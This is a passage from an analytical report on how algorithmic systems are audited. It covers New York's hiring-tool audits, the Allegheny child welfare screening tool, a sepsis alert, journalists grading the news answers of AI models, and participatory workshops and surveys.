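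A positive opinion means only that the platform met the legal standard. The ban on profiled advertising to minors does not cover the promotions that Solarova and colleagues counted on TikTok, so an auditor checking only compliance with the ban would have no reason to look at them. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators can request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, which may help them examine what such audits miss.

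The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk but does not require outside audits of them. Vendors check their own compliance with requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Outside organisations assess mainly biometric systems and AI in products that already need external approval. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools. Even then, European employers would not have to publish impact ratios, so applicants would learn less about selection rates than they can from New York's flawed audits.

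### Who pays, who sets the test and who can withhold results

An auditor in New York City must not work for the employer or vendor, have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest. The city does not approve or license auditors. The table compares these terms with those of the other audits.

| Audit | Who pays | Who sets the test | Who can withhold or redact results |
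| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | The city sets the ratios; employers and auditors have wide choice over the data | The employer publishes a summary, and can decide that the law does not apply |
| State Comptroller | The public | The Comptroller | The audited agency can reply but has no veto |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | The public | The Court | Ministers can reply but have no veto |
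| Digital Services Act | The platform | EU law, with detailed methods left to the auditor | The platform can remove confidential information from the public version, but must give regulators the full report |
| 2020 audit of pymetrics | The vendor | Auditors and vendor, by contract | The vendor had 30 days to fix problems before publication, but no veto |

Who pays for an audit matters less if the client cannot influence the result. The Digital Services Act bans fees that depend on the outcome. It also bars a firm from auditing a platform if it has sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the past year, and limits how long the same firm can audit a platform. New York's guidance contains no such limits. Three firms produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, and nearly all the employers and vendors with reports in both years kept the same auditor.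 So there is little sign that clients changed auditors to get a better result, but an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason not to upset its client.

The auditors' conclusions are another reason for caution. Financial auditors follow professional standards when they give an opinion, but auditors under Local Law 144 can invent their own. One firm declared that tools had "passed" even when the vast majority of applicants had no recorded race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. They recommend clear rules for such verdicts and want employers to register each audit with the city before using a tool, so that employers could not replace an old report without leaving a trace, as some had done.

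A fixed pass mark would make the results harder to ignore, but it would also create a stronger incentive to choose favourable data. It would probably also need significance tests and rules on missing data. Otherwise, one employer could fail because of a handful of applicants, and another could pass because most of its applicants had not stated their race.

In the United States, several developers of the most advanced AI models agreed in 2026 to hire or admit outside auditors. Those arrangements mainly concern catastrophic risks and would not show whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

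Job applicants had little influence over the audit New York requires. Gerchick and colleagues report that Groves and colleagues found industry lobbying helped to narrow the law's definition of a covered tool and to keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits. Civil rights groups took part in the public consultation, but applicants cannot choose the auditor or sue under the law when an employer publishes nothing. Their only formal role is to complain to the city, and most such complaints would probably have been misrouted in the first two years.

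## Field studies of professionals who use, judge or are scored by a system

An auditor can calculate the impact ratios that New York requires without knowing anything about recruitment. It is harder to tell from a spreadsheet whether a hotline worker was right to send an investigator to a family, or whether a doctor missed an infection. Some auditors therefore watch trained professionals use a system, ask them to grade its output, or compare their decisions with its scores.

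The best-documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania has used since August 2016.

### How the Allegheny tool works

State law requires Allegheny County to investigate reports of child abuse. For other concerns, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to open an investigation, or "screen in" the family. About 79% of reports in 2017 were of this second kind.

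The tool uses county records about everyone in the household, including earlier child welfare reports, jail records and behavioural health records. For each child, it estimates the chance that a judge will order removal from home within two years, and converts this into a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score among the children, and the investigator isn't shown it. A score of 18 or more normally makes an investigation the default, though a supervisor can override it.

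Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a web page by the county's Department of Human Services, describes the score as an estimate of how likely the child is to experience harm. But officials decide on removals, and they can miss harm or remove a child unnecessarily. Like the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need, the tool predicts an event found in the records instead of harm itself. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

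One measure of such a tool is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later removed had a higher score than one who wasn't removed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC of Allegheny's tool was 0.72, according to *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county.

### The county's ethics review and evaluations

Before the launch, Allegheny County DHS asked two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, to review the ethics of the plan. DHS published their review and its own reply in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). Dare and Gambrill worked from the developers' papers. They argued that screeners already made mistakes and that their decisions already differed by race, so the tool only had to do better than the screeners. They thought it would, and called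 it ethically appropriate provided that the county trained staff, monitored the results and paid for adequate services.

They accepted that county records might exaggerate the risk in Black families, as arrest records can exaggerate offending. They worried less about it here because a high score leads to an investigation intended to help the family. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether decisions would improve in practice and whether families would experience an investigation as help. Nobody could learn either from the developers' papers.

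The county's reviewers, Dare and Gambrill, wrote that meaningful consent was difficult, perhaps impossible, to obtain, and that a report about a child gave the county some grounds to proceed without it. The county's DHS replied that consent was not a relevant concern, partly because the department already owned the data.

DHS then hired two Stanford researchers through a competitive tender to measure the tool's effects. Their report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigator took further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days.

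The share of accurate decisions rose from 42.9% to 46.6%. It rose from 39.3% to 46.4% for white children, but only from 47.3% to 47.5% for Black children. Decisions not to investigate did not become more accurate. The 11 screeners with enough cases to compare were no more consistent with one another than before, though the sample was too small to detect a modest change.

Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) presents these results as a reduction in racial disparity, which came mainly from the county opening cases for more white children. If a case brings useful help, white children had been missing out, but if it is mostly a burden, the county narrowed the gap largely by burdening more white families. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince do not choose between these readings, because nobody knows the true rate of neglect in either group and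 a change in the gap could therefore be for better or worse.

The county also changed other rules at the launch, such as which families had to receive a preliminary home visit, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate. The same problem affects *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), which examines a later version. Removals within 180 days of a decision to investigate fell by 2.7 percentage points, but they also fell by 1.5 points after reports of abuse, for which screeners did not use the tool. The tool might account for the remaining 1.2 points, though the pandemic makes even this uncertain.

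### What the workers changed

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with decisions based on the score alone. The county gave these university researchers data and access to its staff. If every score of 15 or more had led to an investigation, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children in discretionary reports, a gap of 20 points. The workers, who could see the score but did not have to follow it, investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

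Shortly before the researchers were due to present the paper, the county told them that their data contained errors and sent a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table gives the corrected figures, with a row for children above the county's threshold for a default investigation.

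| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, cut-off of 15 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Score alone, county's default threshold | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

At either cut-off, the score alone would have produced a larger gap than the workers did, so the main finding holds. But the workers reduced the gap only in comparison with a rule the county never used. The gap was almost the same as in their own decisions before they had the tool.

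The correction reversed another result. In the original data, the score alone was accurate for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the new data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show whether the score or the workers are more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, since it judges workers by how well they predict the tool's targets, which is not what the workers were trying to do.

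Watching the screeners showed that they read the allegation for signs of present danger and used old records selectively. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account by the research team, describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse. The worker said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Auditors could not have learned this from the decision records, which contain the score and the decision but not the reasoning.

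Some evidence suggests that screeners did not simply defer to the score. Early on, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) used this as a natural experiment. According to a summary by Allegheny County DHS (2024), screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the scores they were shown. In the tool's first two years, staff also accepted only 61% of its automatic recommendations to investigate.

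*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that newer workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of colleagues who had done the job before the tool existed. Reliance on the score could therefore grow as those colleagues leave. Senior workers were also far more likely to open an investigation, even after the researchers adjusted for the score and other features of the case. Whether a family was investigated thus depended partly on which worker took the call, which is a reason not to treat any one professional's judgement as the correct answer.

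### Two ways to measure the racial gap

Allegheny County DHS concludes in its 2024 review of the research that the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". The review relies heavily on a study now titled *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024). Two of its three authors helped to develop the tool. The three researchers compared changes in discretionary reports with changes in reports that the tool did not affect. Among the highest-risk children, the gap between Black and white investigation rates fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. The county's review lists the paper by Cheng and colleagues in its references but does not discuss the gap they found.

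The two results are compatible. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared children with similar scores, while Cheng and colleagues compared all the Black and white children in discretionary reports. Suppose the county investigated every child who scored above its default threshold and no others. Children with the same score would be treated alike regardless of race, but the county would investigate 32.5% of the Black children and 20.8% of the white children, because a larger share of the Black children have high scores. Whether that is fair depends on whether a given score reflects the same level of danger for both groups, and data on removals ordered by the child welfare system cannot settle this.

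Better evidence comes from Larimer County, Colorado, where Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool. DHS reports that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 50% and the gap in hospital stays for child injuries by 56%. Random assignment rules out most other explanations, and hospital stays for injuries are a more direct measure of harm than an agency's decisions. But DHS gives no margins of error for these figures, and a trial in Colorado cannot show that Allegheny's version has the same effect.

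### The civil liberties critique

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that uses statistics to investigate abuses, examined the tool on their own initiative. In response to their data request, the county gave them the weights of several versions of the model, three months of live data and records containing about 800 variables. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* argues that technical choices in the tool were policy decisions made without democratic oversight.

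Their clearest example is the use of the highest score in the household. If three children score 5, 10 and 18, and the report concerns only the child who scored 5, the screener still sees a "high-risk" family because another child scored 18. Under this policy, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households count as high risk. The county can defend the policy on the grounds that it has always required screeners to consider every child in a report and that all three children live in the same home, but showing all three scores would also meet that requirement.

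The analysts also object to features that a family cannot change, such as past jail or behavioural health records. They argue, in a passage quoted by HRDAG (2023), that these features leave families under permanent suspicion with no means of recourse. Even among children with the top score of 20, fewer than half are later removed from home, though a screener might expect more.

The study shows which families receive the label, but not how many the county investigated because of it, since supervisors often overrode the default. The ACLU also campaigns on this issue and calls child welfare the "family regulation system". The county did not respond to two requests for comment before publication, so readers cannot tell which findings it disputes.

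### Who spoke for the families

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied how public agencies record community participation, using 22 documents from three places, including eight about Allegheny County. The county says it held six meetings to seek input on the project. A process evaluation lists the external stakeholders as DHS staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The county described its consultation as "community engagement", but Pandey and Saxena found no document showing that families took part.

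They also found no sign that officials had considered an objection families raised in separate research, that the tool treats poverty as a danger to children. The county did remove public assistance records from the second version in 2018, which partly addresses that objection.

An important limit of the study is that official documents cannot prove that no parent attended a meeting. For the other two places, the researchers could compare official accounts with a document by a community group, but all eight Allegheny documents come from the county or its contractors. Their evidence about Allegheny is still strong enough that the county should have to show which families it consulted and what they said.

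| Study | Who arranged it | What it examined | Who was heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dare and Gambrill | The county | The developers' plans | Nobody interviewed |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) | The county, by tender | Records before and after the launch | Nobody interviewed |
| Cheng and colleagues | Universities, with county co-operation | Decision records and working practice | Hotline workers |
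| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Two of the tool's developers and a third researcher | Changes in racial gaps | Nobody interviewed |
| ACLU | Two non-profits | Data, model weights and design documents | Nobody interviewed |
| Pandey and Saxena | University researchers | Official records of participation | Nobody interviewed |

None of these studies asked families what an investigation had done to them. DHS's 2024 review, however, summarises a study that held discussion groups with 35 participants, including parents. Their views were largely negative, and some wanted the money to go to families instead. DHS says these concerns "did not appear justified". Evidence about racial gaps may be a fair reply to a factual claim about them, but it does not address the objection to how the county spends its money.

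### From a hospital alert to patients' health

In medicine, an auditor can often check a prediction against a diagnosis. Wong and colleagues did this for a sepsis alert from Epic, a large vendor of hospital software, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, the model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported at least 0.76. At the threshold the researchers tested, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

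A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), found that the model did well when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, but little better than chance when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they suspect an infection, so the model's predictions may have reflected their suspicion. It takes clinical knowledge to think of checking this. Epic has since revised the model, so these results apply to an older version.

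An accurate alert helps patients only if clinicians act on it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that warned clinicians of possible mistakes at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors graded the notes from a sample of them. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Among patients who were contacted later, 3.8% of the assisted group and 4.3% of the other group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

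The graders may also have overestimated the benefit, because they saw only the notes, and an assistant that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make the same care look better. All the clinicians who answered a survey said the assistant had improved their care, but this is weaker evidence than the patients' recovery. OpenAI, whose model powered the assistant, helped to run the study, so the study was not an external audit.

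### Journalists as graders

There is no objective test for whether an AI assistant has summarised a news story properly, so an auditor needs someone to judge it. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists checked each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether it separated fact from opinion.

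Journalists who reviewed AI systems' answers found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. A journalist who covered a story can spot a misattributed quotation or missing background that most readers would not notice.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they compete with the assistants for audiences and want credit for their reporting. They may therefore care more about a missing source than a reader would. The 20% figure covers factual accuracy alone, though readers cannot easily check an answer without sources. "Significant" is also a matter of judgement, and one newsroom may be stricter than another. Having several journalists grade the same answers without knowing which assistant wrote them would show how much the result depends on the grader.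 The companies have replaced the versions tested in mid-2025, so the figures are a baseline for later tests and little guide to current assistants.

### Houston's teachers

Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results. The software compared a class's progress with the district average and divided the difference by its standard error. If a class's progress was 3 points below the average and the standard error was 1.5, the teacher's index was −2. The district used the ratings to help decide whether to keep teachers, but SAS treated the program as a trade secret.

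The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court noted that teachers could not check their own scores and that their expert, who had limited access to the software, could not reproduce them. The district would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score because that would require rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

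The court rejected the argument that the ratings were too irrational to use, but allowed the teachers to go to trial on whether the secrecy denied them a fair procedure. The district settled later that year. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores while the teachers had no way to verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

The teachers knew their classrooms and could have good reason to doubt a score, but they could not show where it was wrong without the data and code. They also had jobs to protect, so their doubts alone would not have proved the ratings inaccurate. The court never decided whether the ratings were accurate. Pupils and their parents, who had the most to gain from a sound way of judging teachers, were not parties to the case.

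## Workshops and surveys in which affected people look for harm

In a participatory audit, affected people help to choose the questions, gather the evidence or judge the results. The Uber drivers who told researchers what to measure are an example. Participants don't need the training that lets hotline workers, doctors and journalists judge a system's output. Organisers usually justify these audits by arguing that affected people notice harms that experts miss. Four studies from 2026 show how the method works, but none had experts examine the same system for comparison.

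### How a participatory audit runs

Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in unusual detail in *All Eyes on the Ranker*. They advertised on a Glasgow university campus, received 32 applications and chose 21 people of mixed ages and backgrounds. Each participant attended one of three two-and-a-half-hour workshops.

The researchers had built their own search engine for Wikipedia articles, so they knew how it ranked results. They also chose the queries, "famous doctor" and "Tylenol". They first had participants check TikTok's explanation of its recommendations against the EU's Digital Services Act, to show them what an audit is. Participants then wrote on sticky notes what mattered to them in search results, such as relevance, accuracy and lack of bias. These notes became the standard for the audit.

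Next, participants tried the search engine on phones or tablets. One version matched keywords, and another used a machine-learning model to judge whether an article fitted the meaning of the query. Participants marked problems on printed screenshots and showed on a diagram of the system where they wanted more information or control. They then listed the possible consequences of search engines' behaviour and linked them to the qualities on their sticky notes. Finally, the researchers sorted the concerns into four categories: what people come to believe, who is missing from the results, how companies build and control the system, and wider social effects such as political polarisation.

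Some audits do without a working system. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, report on a 90-minute workshop at EurIPS, an AI conference, where 16 queer attendees discussed four imagined cases:

- a therapy chatbot for queer youth;
- a free chatbot that uses people's disclosures to target advertisements;
- a system that removes sexually explicit images from social media;
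- the work of people who label hateful content to train moderation software.

Each group of four took one case and had 30 minutes to complete a worksheet. The worksheet divided harms into content (what the system produces), conduct (the behaviour it encourages), contact (the connections it makes or breaks) and contract (the terms people have to accept). Other researchers had devised these categories for risks to children online.

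In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 22 educators in Hawaiʻi to design auditing tools rather than carry out an audit. The educators discussed examples of AI output about Hawaiʻi, then sketched tools that would help them find problems. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected conversations through a browser extension instead of holding a workshop. For two weeks, 26 college students used the extension to submit ChatGPT conversations, say what they had wanted and how the conversation had gone, and give a rating from 1 to 5.

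| Study | Participants | Task | Main finding | Limits the researchers state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rezk and colleagues | 21 people recruited on a campus | Audit a purpose-built search engine | They noticed mostly male, European results but largely missed a planted manipulation | Artificial setting; researchers chose the queries |
| Pranav and colleagues | 16 queer conference attendees | Find harms in four imagined cases | They traced harms in every case to the choice of problem and data | No comparison audit; little time; the worksheet may have steered answers |
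| Zhao and colleagues | 22 public elementary school educators | Design auditing tools | They wanted to trace sources, see whose perspective an answer gives and flag problems | Volunteers from two schools; no students or cultural practitioners |
| Ojewale and colleagues | 26 students at one university | Report on their own ChatGPT use | About 23% of 194 usable conversations failed | Students chose what to report; researchers wrote the form |

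### What the participants found

Some of the problems in Hawaiʻi would have been hard for an outsider to spot. One teacher noticed that ChatGPT had mixed up two traditional stories about Māui, one about finding the islands and one about capturing the sun. The state's standards expect pupils to learn such stories, but an auditor who did not know them might have found the answer convincing.

The educators also needed more than a link to a document to judge whether an answer was right, because Hawaiian proverbs and stories have several interpretations. One group wanted a tool that would show who wrote the source and who had taught the author. A general fact-checking tool would not show this, and its designers would probably not think of it without asking.

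At the queer workshop, participants asked who had defined "sexually explicit" for the moderation system, and whose norms the definition reflected. They pointed out that someone who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem might then see advertisements for casinos. They recognised that a therapy chatbot could do more good than harm for someone who can't safely see a therapist. Because the cases were imaginary, the workshop identified possible harms but produced no evidence of how often they occur.

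All four groups traced harms to decisions that developers make before they build a model. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have agreed partly because they had the same worksheet, with questions for each stage of development, including "Who decided this problem needs solving?"

The student reports concern actual use. Students rated their conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, but the researchers counted 45 of them as failures because the student's comments or rating showed that they had not got what they wanted. The high average hides these failures, as Ojewale and colleagues argue, but the individual ratings reveal many of them. Students gave about 20% of conversations a rating of 3 or lower, and failed conversations averaged 3.02, compared with 4.54 for the rest.

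The written comments were most useful when the rating was misleading. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave the conversation a 4, but wrote that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time. Nothing in the transcript pointed to a failure. The study does not show how common such cases are, because the researchers always read the students' comments before the transcripts. To find out, they could have asked other people to look for failures using only the transcripts.

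ChatGPT failed in 30% of conversations with follow-up messages and 12% of those with a single message. Ojewale and colleagues interpret a long conversation as a sign of difficulty. This is plausible, though difficult tasks probably both need more messages and fail more often. The researchers asked students to report conversations worth reflecting on and to leave out sensitive ones, so the 23% failure rate does not apply to ChatGPT use in general.

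### Whether experts would have missed these harms

Pranav and colleagues say they did not compare their workshop with an expert audit, so they cannot show that it found harms a technical audit would miss. They say only that participants' concerns matched patterns in published research. This match makes the concerns more credible, but it also means an expert who had read the research could have listed many of them.

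Rezk and colleagues base a stronger claim on the results for "famous doctor". The machine-learning version got a perfect score of 1 on NDCG, a standard measure of how close the relevant results are to the top of the list, while participants noticed that the results were mostly European men. But replacing a male doctor with an equally relevant female doctor would not change the score, so NDCG could not have detected this problem. An expert looking for bias would have used a different measure. The researchers even took their Wikipedia articles from a research competition on fair ranking.

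Before participants used the search engine, facilitators had also given them a hint by showing them Wikipedia's results for "chemist" and asking whether anything was missing. According to the workshop plan, this step draws attention to the lack of women and ethnic diversity. Participants who then noticed the same problem among doctors were applying what they had just discussed.

The Glasgow workshops also included a test with a known answer. The researchers took the biography of a woman named Helen Keaney, which normally ranked 17th for "Tylenol", and added "Tylenol", "relevant" and "true" to its title and summary. This moved it into the top five. Participants accepted the results at first and became suspicious only after facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think the model's good results earlier in the session had made people trust it. Computer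 scientists had already published work describing this weakness in the model, so a technical auditor could have known to test for it.

Some evidence suggests that users find problems that experts overlook. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites cases involving search engines, review sites and translation software. These cases show that users can find such problems but not how often they do, because researchers collected the cases after users had succeeded.

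*Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by testing what affected people feared. In earlier research in Kyrgyzstan, caregivers had said that YouTube was leading their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. The researchers used simulated accounts to collect 10,741 videos, and assistants from a local university labelled their languages. YouTube recommended mostly videos in languages other than Kyrgyz, even to accounts that behaved like children who preferred Kyrgyz. An account that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new one. The results were similar in the capital and in a village where people rarely speak Russian.

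This confirms the caregivers' suspicion about the recommendations, though simulated accounts cannot show how the recommendations affect children's speech. Creators may upload far more videos in Russian than in Kyrgyz, which could explain part of the imbalance. Still, the caregivers raised a question that auditors had apparently not investigated, since most audits of this kind take place in the United States or Western Europe. When the team repeated the test in Algeria, YouTube most often recommended recitations from the Quran, not videos in French, the colonial language. The researchers could not interpret this result without knowing what Algerian families worried about.

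A direct test of whether affected people find problems that experts miss would give both groups the same system, time and instructions. Independent judges would then assess the reported problems without knowing who had reported them. The test would also need a second group of experts, to show how many problems more experts would add. Suppose the first group of experts and the affected people each find 20 problems, 12 of which are on both lists. The affected people have added eight. If the second group of experts would have added six, the advantage of asking affected people is two problems.

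### Who stands in for a community

Attendees at the queer workshop worked in fields such as language processing, computer vision and AI policy. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that this group does not fully represent queer communities, and they did not collect the demographic information that would show who was missing. Participants were furthest from the people affected in the case about data labelling. They discussed Kenyan workers who had earned less than $2 an hour, but the paper does not describe any participant as having done such work. They could draw on their own experience of being queer, but knew about the working conditions at least partly from journalists' reports.

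Even people from the same place and profession can disagree. Zhao and colleagues showed the educators a maths problem by ChatGPT about children picking pineapples. Most found it offensive, because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some in one workshop saw no bias. Some participants had never heard of the ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp that an AI image had misrepresented.

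A majority vote could hide such a mistake. Suppose 20 teachers judge the image, and only the four who know the craft reject it. Then 80% have approved a wrong image. Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners from nine technology companies, who had the same concern about majority votes.

Zhao and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people with the closest cultural knowledge, and recording the reasons for disagreements. This makes sense for judging whether a picture of a stamp is accurate, but it is harder to apply to the pineapple problem, because somebody has to decide whose sense of offence counts. The educators also disagreed about who should run an auditing tool. People in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third were interested in letting each school decide.

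Participants' pay also varied widely. The Glasgow researchers paid participants £40 in cash (£16 an hour), and the educators in Hawaiʻi each got a $40 gift card for an hour. The students who reported on ChatGPT entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards, so at least 20 of the 26 got nothing for two weeks of reports. Pranav and colleagues mention consent but not payment when they describe their method. Low pay matters more when a company benefits from the work. Zhao and colleagues warn that people who help improve a company's model may get nothing in return, because the company decides whether to fix what they find.

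### Whom developers involve

Companies could avoid some of these problems by asking affected people earlier. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems. Each answered most questions about one system they had worked on. Of all respondents, 58% said that typical end-users had been involved in developing that system, and 23% said that outside domain experts had. Only 11% said that affected people who do not use the system had been involved, though 32% said that their system affected such people.

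The 11% and 32% are both shares of all 130 respondents, so it would be wrong to conclude that about a third of those who recognised an effect on non-users had involved those non-users. The paper's statistical appendix gives the percentages needed to calculate the correct share.

| Group | Respondents who said the system affected the group | Respondents who involved the group | Share who involved the group, among those who said it was affected |
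| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-users | 97 of 130 | 75 of 130 | 60 of 97 (62%) |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 42 of 130 | 14 of 130 | 6 of 42 (14%) |
| General public | 37 of 130 | 5 of 130 | 3 of 37 (8%) |

Of the 14 respondents who had involved affected non-users, eight had not said that the system affected any non-users. They may have understood the two questions differently, so the survey gives a rough picture of practice. But the gap between users and non-users is too large for such confusion to explain.

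Kallina and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that recognising an effect on a group made no difference to whether developers involved that group. Of the respondents who reported an effect on non-users, 14% had involved them, compared with 9% of those who did not report one. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 14 cases in total, the test could have detected only a large difference.

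The respondents were mostly men living in Europe, and 99 of them came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The researchers think their sample leans towards people interested in involving others, so the true rates across the industry may be lower.

### Consultation without power

Critics of participation argue that a company can consult people, change nothing important and then claim their approval for its product. Kallina and colleagues call this risk "ethics washing". In their ten follow-up interviews, nobody described working out a system's purpose with users or other affected people. Most said their companies consulted outsiders late, once they had something to show. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

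Public bodies can do something similar, as when Allegheny County described meetings with agencies and advocates as "community engagement". A workshop run by independent researchers is less open to this charge because the researchers have no product to defend, but its participants may have no more power. In Glasgow, the researchers added filters and a button that was meant to make the results fairer. One participant compared these to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

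The organisers largely accept the criticism. Rezk and colleagues present participatory audits as a complement to technical ones. Pranav and colleagues want affected people to have a say when developers first define a problem, and audits to lead to concrete demands. Ojewale and colleagues released their software for other communities to adapt, but say that a community also needs the standing to act on what it finds and clear rules about who owns the data.

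They also reply that an audit can be useful even if the company ignores it. The educators in Hawaiʻi rarely talked about changing AI companies. They wanted help deciding whether a lesson was suitable, or whether to use AI at all, and teachers can make those decisions themselves. Escher and colleagues found that Kyrgyz families could reduce the share of Russian recommendations without YouTube's co-operation by having children share a device with older relatives.

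This reply is convincing for tools that people can refuse or adjust. It does not help a welfare recipient in Rotterdam or a family reported to the Allegheny hotline, who cannot opt out of being scored. The operator of such a system can ignore what participants find unless the panel has the authority to make decisions. Organisers could at least ask the operator to agree beforehand to answer each finding in public, much as the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why they reject an auditor's recommendations.

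## Panels that decide which outcomes are acceptable

After workshops have listed harms and audits have measured some of them, somebody has to decide whether an operator may use the system. Several Dutch bodies have given such questions to an advice commission, a panel that decides whether a particular use or measured difference is acceptable, and on what conditions. A city could also set out everyone's concerns in a table, apply a legal test or hold a vote.

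### A table of stakeholders and concerns

Suppose a city has 10,000 welfare recipients, of whom 2,000 have a migration background. Among recipients both with and without a migration background, 5% have a serious error in their claim. The city can investigate 1,000 people a year. If it picks them at random, it finds 50 errors and investigates 950 people needlessly, including 190 with a migration background. If it uses a model that predicts errors, it finds 100 and investigates only 900 people needlessly, but 300 of them have a migration background.

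The table shows what changes for four groups if the city replaces random selection with the model.

| | Needless investigations | Errors found | Equal treatment | Explanation and appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipients with a migration background | 300 instead of 190 | More may have to repay money | Twice the risk of a needless investigation | They need reasons they can contest |
| Other recipients | 600 instead of 760 | More may have to repay money | They gain from the difference | They need reasons they can contest |
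| Caseworkers | 50 fewer wasted investigations | 100 instead of 50 | They may be carrying out discrimination | They have to explain scores they did not produce |
| Taxpayers | They pay for 50 fewer | The city recovers more money | They may have to fund compensation, as after DUO's checks | They cannot judge a policy with secret criteria |

If all recipients shared one row, the city would see needless investigations fall from 950 to 900 and might conclude that recipients were better off. Whoever chooses the rows can therefore hide the main harm the model does.

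Even with the right rows, the table does not show whether the model's results are acceptable. The model finds 50 more errors and spares 160 other recipients a needless investigation, but leads to 110 more needless investigations of people with a migration background. The city could score each cell and add up the scores, but then splitting taxpayers into two rows, such as residents and businesses, would double their influence.

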